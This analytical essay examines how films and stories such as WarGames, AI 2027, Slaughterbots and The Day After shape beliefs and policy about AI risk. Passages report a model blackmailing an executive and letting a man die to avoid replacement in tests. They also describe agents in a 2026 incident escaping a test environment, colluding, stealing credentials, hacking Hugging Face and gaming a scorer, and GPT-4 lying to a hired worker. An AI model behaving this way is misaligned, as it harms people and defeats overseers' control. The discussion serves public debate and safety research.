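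Reed's remark implies that Biden was already worried, and the rest of the report supports this. Biden's Cabinet had discussed AI at two meetings and his science advisers had discussed it at two more. He had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software that could imitate a voice from three seconds of recording. Technology companies had promised to adopt some safety measures. According to *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, Reed was in charge of the administration's AI strategy and hosting outside experts at the White House that spring, before the film came out in July.

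Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had little to do with the plot of *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning*. It required leading developers to give the government their safety test results, and told one federal agency to write safety standards and another to issue guidance on labelling AI-generated content. The Associated Press traced the labelling to Biden's worries about fake images and about criminals who phone older people using a relative's voice. The order came closest to the Entity, the film's rogue AI, when its definition of the most powerful models mentioned systems that could evade human control by deception. Researchers had been warning about that for years. The film may have made Biden more willing to approve such language, but there is no evidence that it did.

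The story became more dramatic as journalists repeated it. Two days after the first report, another article in Fortune said that the Entity "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. A day later, *Biden Got Freaked Out About AI and National Security* (2023) said that the film "particularly" alarmed him, more than the fake images and cloned voices did. Both articles relied on the same sentence from Reed.

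### A vice president reads *AI 2027*

The best-known official to have cited *AI 2027* is J. D. Vance, the American vice president. In May 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead writer, and asked in his opening questions when Skynet would be fully operational (Douthat 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). Vance told Douthat in a later interview that he had read Kokotajlo's paper.

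Douthat asked Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans might then be "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. Much of the plot of *AI 2027* concerns a race with a Chinese company, and some readers thought the scenario had failed because Vance seemed to have come away more worried about losing a race with China than about losing control of AI. Others were encouraged that a vice president would consider a pause.

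The interview can't show whether the scenario influenced Vance, because American officials had been talking about competition with China for years and he could have given the same answer without reading anything by Kokotajlo. Nobody seems to have traced a particular policy to the scenario either. A story written to warn about one danger may still strengthen a reader's existing belief in another, especially if most of the story's conflict comes from the second.

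### Films in hearings and headlines

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, used a film as a reason to act much more openly. At a hearing on 25 June 2025, he played a clip from *The Matrix* and said it showed the last humans fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control" (transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). He described the army as a form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. He called the nightmare scenario "a wake-up call for Congress", then announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to humans.

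This is very close to the mistake Yudkowsky described, and it also mixed up two dangers. The machines in *The Matrix* obey nobody, but Krishnamoorthi immediately went on to warn that China was trying to dominate AGI, and that this would lead to Americans being spied on and suppressed. Fear of Chinese control is a reason to want America to build AGI first, while fear that nobody will control it is a reason to want everyone to slow down, and the clip could not help the committee choose between them.

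He relied on more than the film, also showing a therapy chatbot that had encouraged a teenager who wanted to get rid of his parents, and a news clip of a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun. His bill didn't depend on the film's plot either, because a rule that AI systems must obey the law would cover fraud as well as war. Writing such a rule is much easier than making a system follow it.

Krishnamoorthi and a Republican member, Neal Dunn, also asked about experiments by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described a test in which Claude worked as an assistant at a fictional company. Claude read emails implying that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair, and in some runs it threatened to reveal the affair. Clark also confirmed that in another test, an AI called Alex had let a man called Kyle die to avoid being replaced.

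Researchers invented the company, Kyle and the danger he was in for these tests, but nobody scripted the model's responses. Unlike events in fiction, those responses were real observations and therefore evidence, though they don't show how often a model would behave like this in ordinary use. Clark said that the situation was extreme and that nobody had yet seen the blackmail in the real world. Dunn was still disturbed by the idea that his computer might turn on him and use his banking data. The affair and the blackmail probably made the test easier to remember than a duller one that was equally informative.

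The Hugging Face incident in July 2026 gave lawmakers a real example of AI acting against its makers' wishes, but journalists still compared it to a film. WTOP News' *For some, so-called ‘Skynet Day’ came too close to sci-fi* (2026), an Associated Press article, began by saying that the director James Cameron "did warn us" and that Skynet now looked more like a forecast. It added that the Skynet of the films was not at hand. Skynet starts a nuclear war, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment, stole credentials and broke into a company's servers. Both involve an AI system escaping control, which researchers had predicted based on arguments.

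Lawmakers mostly argued from the incident. In a letter to the Speaker of the House on 10 August, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) asked for hearings because models from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked other organisations. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) reported that senators would hear from three experts, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley, at a Senate hearing on "Rogue AI" on 30 September, wanted developers to be liable for harm in the same way as other manufacturers. Chris Painter, president of the research organisation METR, asked for more public information about AI capabilities and incidents.

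Schneier's warning about real attacks also applies to the Hugging Face incident. A law that just required companies to seal their test environments more tightly would, like the rule about shoes, be useful only if the next incident resembled the last one. Liability and disclosure rules don't depend on predicting the next incident, because a company would have to pay for a harm or report an incident whatever form it took, though neither rule would help much after a catastrophe that left nobody to sue.

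Headlines are a poor guide to what lawmakers think. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) described the Senate as grappling with "Terminator" fears after opponents blocked Senator John Kennedy's bill for an AI kill switch, but the headline didn't attribute the word to any senator. No published study seems to have counted how often legislators or journalists mention films when they discuss AI. A useful count would have to separate editors' words from politicians' words, and politicians who offer a film as a reason from those who use it as an illustration or a joke. Krishnamoorthi's clip would count as a reason, but one hearing can't show how many politicians use films that way.

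### How far to trust the anecdotes

A president who changes the law after seeing a film makes a better story than one who attends four meetings, so good-story bias probably affects what people believe about fiction's influence on governments as well as about AI. The Biden anecdote grew in the retelling within three days, and the story of Reagan's question to Vessey has grown too. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, wrote in a notice about a talk by Kaplan that Reagan had ordered his national security advisers to look into the threat. In Kaplan's book, Reagan asked a question and Vessey offered to find out the answer.

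The people who tell these stories also have interests. Reed was speaking to reporters about his own boss on the day of a major announcement. Lasker would naturally like his film to have mattered. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised him, told MEL Magazine that the film had led both superpowers to disconnect more of their military systems, but he gave no evidence. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the Camp David screening, calls it "just not true" that films influenced Reagan's policies on the Soviet Union and nuclear weapons, and says Reagan watched them to be entertained. But Weinberg was loyal to Reagan and may have disliked the idea of a president taking his policy from the cinema. His denial also doesn't cover computer security, and he agrees that Reagan brought up *WarGames* with members of Congress a few days after the screening.

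Reagan's screening of *WarGames* and the directive he signed, NSDD-145, are both documented, and people with opposite interests agree that he talked about the film. It is much harder to show that the directive would not have existed without the film. Fifteen months passed between the screening and the directive, and dozens of officials with their own reasons for wanting a policy had time to contribute.

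A film and a policy may also be linked only by coincidence. Weinberg says the Reagans showed films at Camp David on Friday and Saturday nights, and anyone who watches that many will sometimes see one about a danger that some department is already studying. The film becomes an anecdote only if a policy follows. Drafts of the Biden order from before and after his weekend at Camp David would be better evidence than anyone's memory, because they would show whether he or his staff had added anything in between.

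## Calling AI risk "science fiction" as a reason to dismiss it

Fiction can also make a danger seem less likely than it is, because people find it hard to take a warning seriously once it reminds them of a film. H. G. Wells made an early complaint about this at the end of his 1897 essay *The Extinction of Man*. If some "poor story-writing man" put the "sober probability" of human extinction into a tale, he wrote, every reviewer in London would tell him that his theme was utterly impossible. Beard and Torres open their history of research on existential risk with this remark.

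Wells argued from the fossil record that many kinds of animal had dominated the Earth and then died out, and he saw no reason why people should be an exception. He suggested they might be replaced or destroyed by giant land crabs, octopuses that acquire a taste for human flesh, African ants that spread after settlers kill off their predators, or a new disease that kills everyone. Today the first three sound like monster films, while governments have plans for pandemics, though not for one that kills everyone. A reviewer who rejected all four because they sounded like tales would have been right about the crabs, but would have had no way to tell that disease was a more serious threat.

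In his essay on the Read the Sequences website, Yudkowsky warned against absurdity bias, the tendency to reject a possibility because it sounds silly. He thought someone could rig a debate about AI by forcing people to refute *The Terminator* first.

Good-story bias makes a robot war feel more likely, but the same person can also dismiss AI risk as science fiction. A viewer may find a robot war easy to picture and still assume that anyone who warns her about AI got the idea from films. Researchers don't seem to have measured which effect is larger.

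### Who makes the argument

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, complained on a podcast in January 2026 that respected people had painted a "doomer narrative, end of the world narrative, science fiction narrative." He added that many people had grown up enjoying science fiction but that it didn't help the industry, society or governments (Landymore, *Nvidia CEO Says Everyone Should Stop Being So Negative About AI*). He also granted that the people he was criticising say many sensible things. By September he was calling it irresponsible and unscientific to predict that AI could destroy humanity within a few years (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, 2026).

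The same month, Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, called the people who make such predictions a "doomsday cult" that had been prophesying since the early 2000s, "since before AI was a thing." He didn't mention science fiction; Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley's Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026) added that phrase. The computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote in an older Halloween letter, The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, that scenarios of AI taking over rest "less on science than science fiction."

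Some writers blame films more directly. R Street Institute's *Terminators aren't coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026) opens by saying that people "steeped in dystopian movies" can easily start planning a bunker. Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) suggests that someone's position may depend on how deeply they internalised *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. Films could also influence people who dismiss the danger, since someone who expects Skynet may relax when nothing like it appears.

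Put as an argument, the dismissal has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People who expect an AI catastrophe got the idea from science fiction.
2. Science fiction is no evidence about the future.
3. Their expectation is therefore unfounded.

Yudkowsky would accept the second premise. The first is true of some people, since Beard and Torres think early reading of such fiction influenced many scholars in the field. But the conclusion follows only if those people have no other grounds. Someone who became curious about AI by reading a novel at fifteen may have entirely different reasons for her views at forty.

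The origin of a belief matters when the belief has no other support. Suppose a man puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent but would have said 4 percent if he had never seen a film about one. If he learns that films are not evidence, he should lower his estimate to 4 percent but not to zero, because the 4 percent never depended on the films.

Sankar's point about dates is a different objection. People who predicted disaster in the early 2000s couldn't have tested today's systems, but they also couldn't have adjusted their predictions to fit the results. An early prediction that came true would therefore deserve more credit than a late one, but only if it included something that today's AI systems could have proved wrong.

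Several critics also question the motives of people who warn about AI. Stephen Messer says in *The death of humanity* (2026), a commentary in Fortune, that everyone telling that story "is selling you something." Ng lists what people might gain by spreading fear, including investors, attention and laws that burden their competitors. Huang has a financial interest too, because Nvidia makes the chips that developers use to train AI models and he worries that warnings will lead to regulation. Ng concedes that other people's motives are hard to guess and that arguments about the issues themselves should count for most.

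### A book full of parables

The most careful version of the dismissal is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize. It responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nearly every chapter of the book opens with an allegory or is itself a story, and one of its three parts is entirely about a fictional AI called Sable. The chapter with the main argument has about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented AI company, but Barnett and colleagues found almost no research on real systems in it. They concluded that the book's ideas might make "interesting speculative fiction" but were a poor guide to policy.

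Unlike Huang and Sankar, Barnett and colleagues also examined the other grounds. The book's online appendix lists real misbehaviour by AI systems, such as blackmail in a test, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users. Barnett and colleagues answered that such behaviour is rare, and that because it is human behaviour, it doesn't support the claim that AI systems have alien motives. They also objected that Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour as uninformative, on the reasoning that a system with bad aims might act friendly too.

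If an AI system is equally likely to behave in a friendly way whether or not it has dangerous aims, its friendliness is not evidence that it is safe. But a theory that fits whatever AI systems do gets no support from their behaviour either. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need either an argument that doesn't depend on how AI systems behave or a prediction that could turn out to be false.

One commenter on the essay defended the first option, arguing that dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI systems are very capable, so arguments about it have to be partly logical and the lack of experiments doesn't refute them. Another thought alien motives were beside the point, because one human who became superintelligent might also be a disaster. Critics can dispute both replies without mentioning Sable.

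### Whether AI doom is itself a good story

Sceptics can also turn Bostrom's argument against people who worry about AI, whose warnings often have a villain, a deadline and heroes. Philip Ball reports in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Ng says that talk of extinction lets people "play savior." On Bostrom's reasoning, people who have absorbed this story should lower their estimates of the risk.

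The long record of failed prophecies adds to the suspicion. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming among the technological disasters that people expected to end civilization, and observes that demand for such apocalypses "is much greater than the supply." It dates the first popular one to just after the First World War, when many thinkers feared that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilization. Some expected air raids on cities to destroy it. The raids came, but had far less effect than they had predicted.

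That example suggests that people may be right about the kind of harm and wrong about its size. But the record as a whole is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of extinction, and people may have prevented some of the other predicted disasters. Palladium grants that people should judge each prediction's reasoning separately.

Richard Hanania, in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, tried to quantify the suspicion. He listed eight reasons why AI might not destroy humanity, such as extra intelligence bringing little advantage or AI being easy to align, and gave each a probability between 10 and 35 percent. If any one of them is true, the catastrophe doesn't happen. Treating them as independent, he found an 88 percent chance that at least one is true, which leaves a 12 percent chance of catastrophe. After allowing for the chance that nobody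 could prevent it, he put the probability of a preventable catastrophe at 4 percent.

Hanania said he had made the numbers up, and he noticed that some of his reasons overlap. One is a special case of another, and two more are very similar. Merging each pair and keeping the higher probability raises the chance of catastrophe from 12 to about 22 percent. He replied that he could also split the reasons further, which would make catastrophe look less likely. But splitting "alignment is easy" into ten ways it could be easy shouldn't change the probability that it is easy, so any drop in the estimate would come from the method. A commenter pointed out that the same method would lead to the opposite conclusion if someone listed many ways for AI to kill everyone.

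Hanania concluded that the side with "an elaborate story to tell" has the burden of proof, and that people can dismiss most science fiction without saying exactly where each book goes wrong. The conjunction rule supports him on elaborate stories, but not on the general claim that AI might somehow cause a catastrophe. Hanania doesn't dismiss the risk himself, since he thinks 4 percent is high enough for people to work on it.

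The size of Bostrom's correction should depend on which stories someone has heard. As in the example with weights, a future feels too likely only to people who hear about it unusually often. Someone who reads about AI takeover every day therefore has more reason to lower their estimate of it than most viewers, who have heard mainly about robot wars.

The drama is also mostly in the campaign to prevent the disaster. Coxon's resignation and the race to stop the companies make a good story whatever happens later, while a sudden extinction would have no heroes. The deadline deserves the most doubt, because "by the end of the decade" is more exciting than "at some point" but can't be more probable.

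### The dangers that worry people

The usual reply is that people who study AI risk mostly fear things that would make poor films. When Yudkowsky complained about *The Matrix*, he had in mind a superintelligence that uses nanotechnology to win almost at once. Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that turns the solar system into a giant calculator has no villain, and neither does a gradual loss of control.

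This argument is a good answer to the claim that the fears come from films, but it is weaker evidence that the fears are justified, since a dull idea can still be wrong. Some people who worry about AI also tell dramatic stories, including *AI 2027* and the story of Sable. Death by nanotechnology will sound like science fiction to most people whether or not it would make a good film.

Picturing AI risk as a film plot still makes it easier to dismiss. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* argues that AI is unlikely to launch "a Hollywood-style war" because it depends on electricity, chips, cooling and technicians. It adds that people could cut the power, and that a truly intelligent machine might see that destroying its own supplies would be self-defeating. This argument is weaker against a slow loss of control than against open war, because people rarely switch off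 systems that are doing useful work. A machine that understood its dependence on people might also wait until it no longer depended on them. The danger the essay does warn about is incomplete systems "acting on narrow objectives," which fairly describes Bostrom's calculator.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Critics have good reason to distrust frightening reports about real AI systems. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that OpenAI's GPT-4 had hired a worker online to solve a puzzle meant to keep robots out of websites, and had lied to him about being a robot. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (April 2026) checked the records and found that researchers had told the model to hire someone, given it an account and a false name, and helped it with the task, although the model made up the lie itself. The essay concluded that such accounts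 were "just stories" or marketing copy, and that there was no reason to fear AI systems tricking people to avoid a shutdown unless people told them to.

Geoffrey Hinton, who had told a similar story in a lecture, replied that any sufficiently intelligent agent will realise that it needs to survive to reach the goals people give it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell disagreed, saying that someone you ask for a cup of coffee doesn't start by accumulating all the world's resources. But she warned that a system with access to a bank account could cause a catastrophe even if it was only playing a role.

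In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. About 1,200 agents that it had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake.

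The agents were cheating on an exam, and nothing in the findings suggests that they hated anyone. They weren't trying to preserve themselves, either. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra's personal account, describes agents that volunteered for experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn something. Cotra had expected to find that they wanted to steal the answers. Someone watching for a film villain like Skynet would have looked for the wrong signs.

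The case also weakens the dismissal. Sankar said two months later that predictions of AI destroying humanity had "no rooting in a technical reality." The attack doesn't show that AI will destroy humanity, but warnings about AI also rest on smaller claims, such as that AI systems will deceive people, work together without permission and harm strangers while pursuing a harmless goal. All of these things happened. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the investigators found that some joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. The agents didn't need a will to survive to do this, so there would still be reason to worry even if Mitchell is right about coffee.

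The evidence has limits. The investigators had more than a thousand very long records to read, so they relied heavily on AI tools that often make mistakes. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report. And one incident is weak evidence of how often such things will happen.

Even Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score by cheating, among the most plausible risks because it had already happened. The attack grew out of reward hacking on a much larger scale. They could fairly say that the attack also supports their wider view, since developers found a serious problem before the systems were too powerful to stop and can now work on it. Cotra is much less confident. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack feels to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover. The agents were trying to fool a scorer and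 made little effort to hide from people, but she fears that later ones will hide better.

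## Whether the argument counts against advocacy through fiction

Millions of people watch films and few read technical reports, so someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe may want to make a film about it. But if a film is no evidence about the future, a campaigner who frightens the public with one seems to be exploiting the mistake that Yudkowsky described. The case against such campaigns combines his argument and Bostrom's with an idea of Scott Alexander's:

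1. Fiction changes what people believe.
2. It would change their beliefs just as much if the threat were imaginary.
3. It is wrong, or self-defeating, to persuade people by a method that works as well for falsehoods as for truths.
4. Storytellers have to distort a threat to hold an audience.
5. People who want to warn the public about AI should therefore not use fiction.

The complaint about persuading people through stories would apply even to a perfectly accurate film, so it is separate from the complaint about distortion, which someone who sees nothing wrong with that method could still make.

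### Weapons for either side

Alexander set out the complaint about method in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), an essay on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He was replying to the writer Tim Harford, who had suggested using human-interest stories and documentaries to get people interested in facts again. Alexander pointed out that a health agency can make a moving documentary about a smoker who got lung cancer, but tobacco companies can then make one about a man who got cancer from asbestos and recovered thanks to research they funded. He assumed that equally good film-makers would make equally convincing films, whatever the facts are.

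He called such methods symmetric weapons because they work as well for people who are wrong as for people who are right. He considered logical debate an asymmetric weapon because, when both sides are patient and honest, the side with the truth can present stronger evidence. He argued that campaigners who rely on documentaries should expect to win about half the time, and only by luck.

Alexander objected only to treating symmetric weapons, such as stories, as a long-term solution. He wrote that if he met Stalin and happened to have a gun, he would shoot him, even though Stalin could just as easily have been the one with the gun. Refusing to use symmetric weapons is a handicap because the other side will use them anyway. His later work on *AI 2027* is therefore consistent with the essay.

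Debate is slow, as he admitted, and works on one willing person at a time. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe within a few years may feel there is no time for it. That is the best excuse for using a story, but the same person would also have little time to correct the public if the story proved wrong.

Alexander's estimate of winning half the time assumes that neither side has a built-in advantage. In fiction about AI, the side raising the alarm has one, because it is much easier to write a gripping film about a dangerous AI than about a safe one. LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* defines an asymmetric weapon as one that is inherently more powerful for one side of a conflict. Fiction about AI fits that definition, and it favours alarm whether or not alarm is justified. If the public learned about AI only from campaign films, it would tend to be too afraid of the dangers in those films even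 if AI were quite safe.

### *Slaughterbots*

In November 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks, released *Slaughterbots*, a film of just under eight minutes. In it, the head of a fictional company demonstrates a tiny drone that recognises faces and carries an explosive charge. The drone blows open a mannequin's skull, and swarms of these drones later kill activists and politicians. The film came out during United Nations meetings on autonomous weapons.

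The computer scientist Stuart Russell came up with the idea for the film. In an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he told Crowder (2017) that he had been failing to explain the danger to officials and the public. A very senior Defense Department official had assured him that there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet. Russell was instead worried about attackers using tens of thousands of drones. They couldn't find enough human pilots for that many, but if software chooses the targets, they can launch as many as they can buy.

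This story is the best reply to the claim that campaigners should avoid fiction. The official was already thinking of the wrong film. If Russell had written only technical papers, the official might have gone on dismissing a danger that Russell had never warned him about. The journalists Yudkowsky describes made the same framing error when they asked whether the future would be like *2001*, but the official's error made him too calm.

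Russell could have corrected the official with a single sentence, but it would not have reached the public. The public may not have needed correcting, though. Few people in Carpenter and Young's survey mentioned science fiction unprompted, so many viewers may not have been thinking of Skynet. Keeping quiet leaves old film images in place only for people who rely on them.

The security analyst Paul Scharre, who helped to write the Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, attacked the film a month after its release. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), the opening of an article for the magazine IEEE Spectrum, he granted that it worked very well as propaganda but said that it failed "miserably" as an argument for a ban. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes more of the article. Scharre agreed that the technology existed, but he objected to four assumptions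 in the film:

- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- Nobody will have an effective defence against them.
- Governments can't keep military weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

He called these assumptions questionable at best, and said that something as simple as chicken wire could defeat the drones in the film.

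Russell had already discussed defences in his interview, when Crowder asked about the fictional executive's boast that nothing can stop the drones. Russell answered that of course a salesman would say that. But he also said he knew of no effective defence against large swarms, although the Defense Department had been looking for one for more than a decade. The navy had a laser that could shoot down one fairly large drone at a time. The film can't help settle his factual disagreement with Scharre, since its drones are computer animations and get past every defence because the script was written that way.

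The plot needs all four assumptions, but Russell's argument about numbers needs only the first two, because a government could use the swarms itself. Suppose, for illustration, that each assumption has a 50 percent chance of being true given the ones before it. The whole plot then has a probability of about 6 percent, while the danger Russell describes has a probability of 25 percent. In that case, a critic could refute the part about terrorists and leave most of the danger in place.

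The film-makers invited this criticism by giving terrorists such a large part. Russell himself told Crowder that someone using only a few dozen drones might as well have people pilot them, which counts against that part of the plot.

Some of the distortion probably came from turning the argument into a drama. Russell wrote a one-page outline and said that little of it survived. The production company came up with the executive's presentation and, he thought, also suggested the title. The presentation was a good idea because it lets a character explain how the weapon works. But the drones also fall quickly into terrorists' hands, and there is no defence against them. These plot points make the story more exciting, and they are also what Scharre found hardest to believe.

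At the end of the film, Russell appears as himself and asks viewers to help stop autonomous weapons. Even a viewer who accepts the danger still needs a reason to think that a ban would prevent it. Scharre argued that hobby drones were already so common that nothing could keep crude versions away from terrorists. Russell compared autonomous weapons to chemical weapons. Anyone can look up a recipe for a chemical weapon, he said, but nobody mass-produces them because of the treaty. Both could be right, since a treaty might prevent mass production without stopping terrorists from building a few drones themselves. Viewers can weigh this argument only if they also read the interview and the criticism.

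The engineer Robert Marks, one of the film's critics, also used fiction. In the Mind Matters article, he argued for developing AI weapons and referred to *The Man in the High Castle*, a series set in a world where the Nazis got the atomic bomb first and won the war. Someone who knew only these two stories would have no reason to prefer either conclusion, which is Alexander's point about symmetric weapons.

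The Future of Life Institute continued to use fiction. Jones (2021), in *Special Newsletter*, announced a sequel, *if human: kill()*, and acknowledged that some people had called the first scenario unrealistic. In the sequel, the weapons are available to any group that wants to commit large-scale violence, so the institute kept the part of the plot that Scharre had doubted most.

### *The Day After*

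Peter Lee, who works on politics and ethics at the University of Portsmouth, said that *Slaughterbots* risked causing panic and distress. People had made the same prediction about a much bigger film, *The Day After*, which about 100 million Americans watched on television on 20 November 1983. In it, a nuclear war destroys Kansas City and radiation kills survivors in the surrounding area.

*Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) describes how both sides in the nuclear weapons debate expected the film to change people's minds. Groups that wanted a freeze on nuclear weapons obtained advance copies and organised viewing parties. One activist boasted that the ABC network was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue." Conservatives predicted hysteria, and members of a doctors' group cleared their schedules for the next day to help distraught viewers. Some viewers were very upset,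 but the telephone helplines were mostly quiet.

The film is a partial counterexample to the claim that storytellers must distort a threat to hold an audience. Nobody wins, no hero prevents the war, and the writer's sources included two government publications on the effects of nuclear weapons. But by Overpeck's account, controversy added tens of millions of viewers, and a film without that controversy might have done much worse.

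Commercial pressure mainly made the film vaguer. The makers dropped a reference to American missiles in Western Europe, and advertisers still reportedly paid less than ABC had first asked. The makers also gave up the Defense Department's help because it wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union. The finished film showed in detail what nuclear weapons do but included little about how a war might start or be prevented. Reagan's communications director, David Gergen, had a political motive for complaining about this, but he was right that the film left out the subject people disagreed about.

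In *Before and after the day after* (1986), Crossen, Smith and colleagues used random telephone surveys across the country, before and after the broadcast on the evening itself. The film did not transform people's views of weapons or nuclear war, or start a new movement against nuclear weapons. The only surprise was that it helped Reagan, whose policies the campaigners opposed. The researchers called this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect.

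Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found much larger effects by asking different questions. They surveyed households two weeks before the film and again after it. Afterwards, people thought about nuclear war more, and their estimates of its probability had changed. They thought they were less likely to survive one and had less desire to. They also felt less able to help prevent one through their own political actions, but were more likely to say they intended to try.

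The two studies are compatible, because people can think about a danger more, and feel worse about it, without changing their minds about what the government should do. Opinion on the freeze also had little room to move. According to Overpeck, as many as eight in ten Americans already supported a freeze in 1982, but about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would keep to it. A film about the effects of nuclear weapons gave them no reason to trust the Soviet Union more.

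It is hard to say how much effect *The Day After* itself had. Many of the changes that Schofield and Pavelchak measured also appeared in people who had not watched the film, and the two researchers suggest that the publicity was partly responsible. Other news may have contributed as well, because US-Soviet relations were very bad that autumn. In a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, Powell used survey data to show that the feeling that nuclear war was close had peaked in 1982 and was already declining when the film appeared. The film doesn't seem to have reversed that trend.

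Viewers also interpreted the film to fit what they already believed. A television programme followed two families who disagreed about disarmament, and both families thought the film supported it. The family that opposed disarmament called the film propaganda, while the other thought it would wake up complacent people.

Reagan saw the film before the public did. Mental Floss quotes his diary, where he wrote that it left him "greatly depressed" and that the country had to do everything it could "to have a deterrent." He had believed in deterrence before he saw the film. Overpeck finds no immediate effect on his foreign policy, and notes that Reagan kept insisting on new missiles in Europe. Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues instead that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy.

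Both could be right if the change came later, but the film would then be one cause among several. Earlier that November, the Soviet military had nearly mistaken a NATO exercise for the start of a nuclear attack, and that real event was a much better reason to change a policy than a film.

The most worrying result for campaigners is that the film helped the other side. A story can make people afraid without making them agree on what to do. Just after the broadcast, Secretary of State George Shultz said on television that the film showed why nuclear war was unacceptable, and that this view had been the basis of American policy for decades. A film about an AI catastrophe might similarly lead some viewers to support slowing down and others to want their own country to build the technology first. Vance's response to *AI 2027* may be an example.

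These studies support only part of the claim that fiction changes what people believe. A film that hardly changes people's minds does little harm, but campaigners also have little reason to pay for it. If a film does change people's minds, its makers need some justification for using it.

### Asking for attention

One justification is that a writer can show people a danger through a story without saying how likely it is. The makers of *Slaughterbots* hoped it would draw attention to a crisis they saw coming, according to *'Slaughterbots' Video Depicts a Dystopian Future of Autonomous Killer Drones*. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* partly for a similar reason.

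An example with invented numbers shows why the difference between attention and persuasion matters. Suppose there are 1,000 people, and an argument about some danger convinces 30 percent of those who hear it if the danger is real. If the danger isn't real, the argument convinces only 10 percent, because some listeners notice its flaws. A film can lead more people to the argument, or it can convince people who never hear the argument.

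| What the campaign does | Convinced if the danger is real | Convinced if it isn't | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No film, and 100 people hear the argument | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| A film leads 400 people to the argument | 120 | 40 | 3 |
| The film also convinces 200 people who never hear the argument | 320 | 240 | 1.3 |

A film that only attracts attention reaches four times as many people, and their worry is as good a guide to the truth as before. But if the danger isn't real, the film misleads 40 people instead of 10. When the film also convinces people directly, the campaign gains many more supporters, but their worry becomes a poor guide. A legislator might start out thinking the danger is 50 percent likely to be real, then learn that a randomly chosen voter is worried. She should raise her estimate to 75 percent if there was no film or the film only attracted attention, but only to 57 percent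 if it also convinced people directly.

In this sense, persuading people by a method that ignores the truth can defeat its own purpose. The campaigners gain supporters, but anyone who knows how they did so has less reason to listen. If the legislator doesn't know this, the campaign will succeed whether or not the danger is real.

*Slaughterbots* drew more than 2 million views and dozens of news stories, according to CNAS, and it provoked Scharre to write a detailed rebuttal. Views don't show how many people went on to read an argument, however. The results for *The Day After* suggest that a film rarely attracts attention without also changing beliefs, because people's estimates of the probability of war changed along with how much they thought about it. Film-makers can't ensure that a film only attracts attention, but they can make it easy for viewers to find the argument and the objections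 to it.

Campaigners might also reply that all communication uses methods that help false claims as well as true ones, such as clear charts and well-written paragraphs. This is a good reply to a general ban on stories, because nobody thinks campaigners have a duty to write badly. But readers of a clear paragraph can usually see which claim to dispute, while viewers of *Slaughterbots* would have to work out for themselves, as the film plays, the four assumptions that Scharre identifies.

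### Stories as training data

A newer objection would apply even if no viewer were ever misled. Developers train language models to predict enormous amounts of text, which presumably includes plenty of writing about hostile AI. If much of the writing about AI describes systems that deceive or attack people, a model presented as an AI may behave similarly, because such text usually continues that way. Warnings about AI would then help cause the behaviour they describe.

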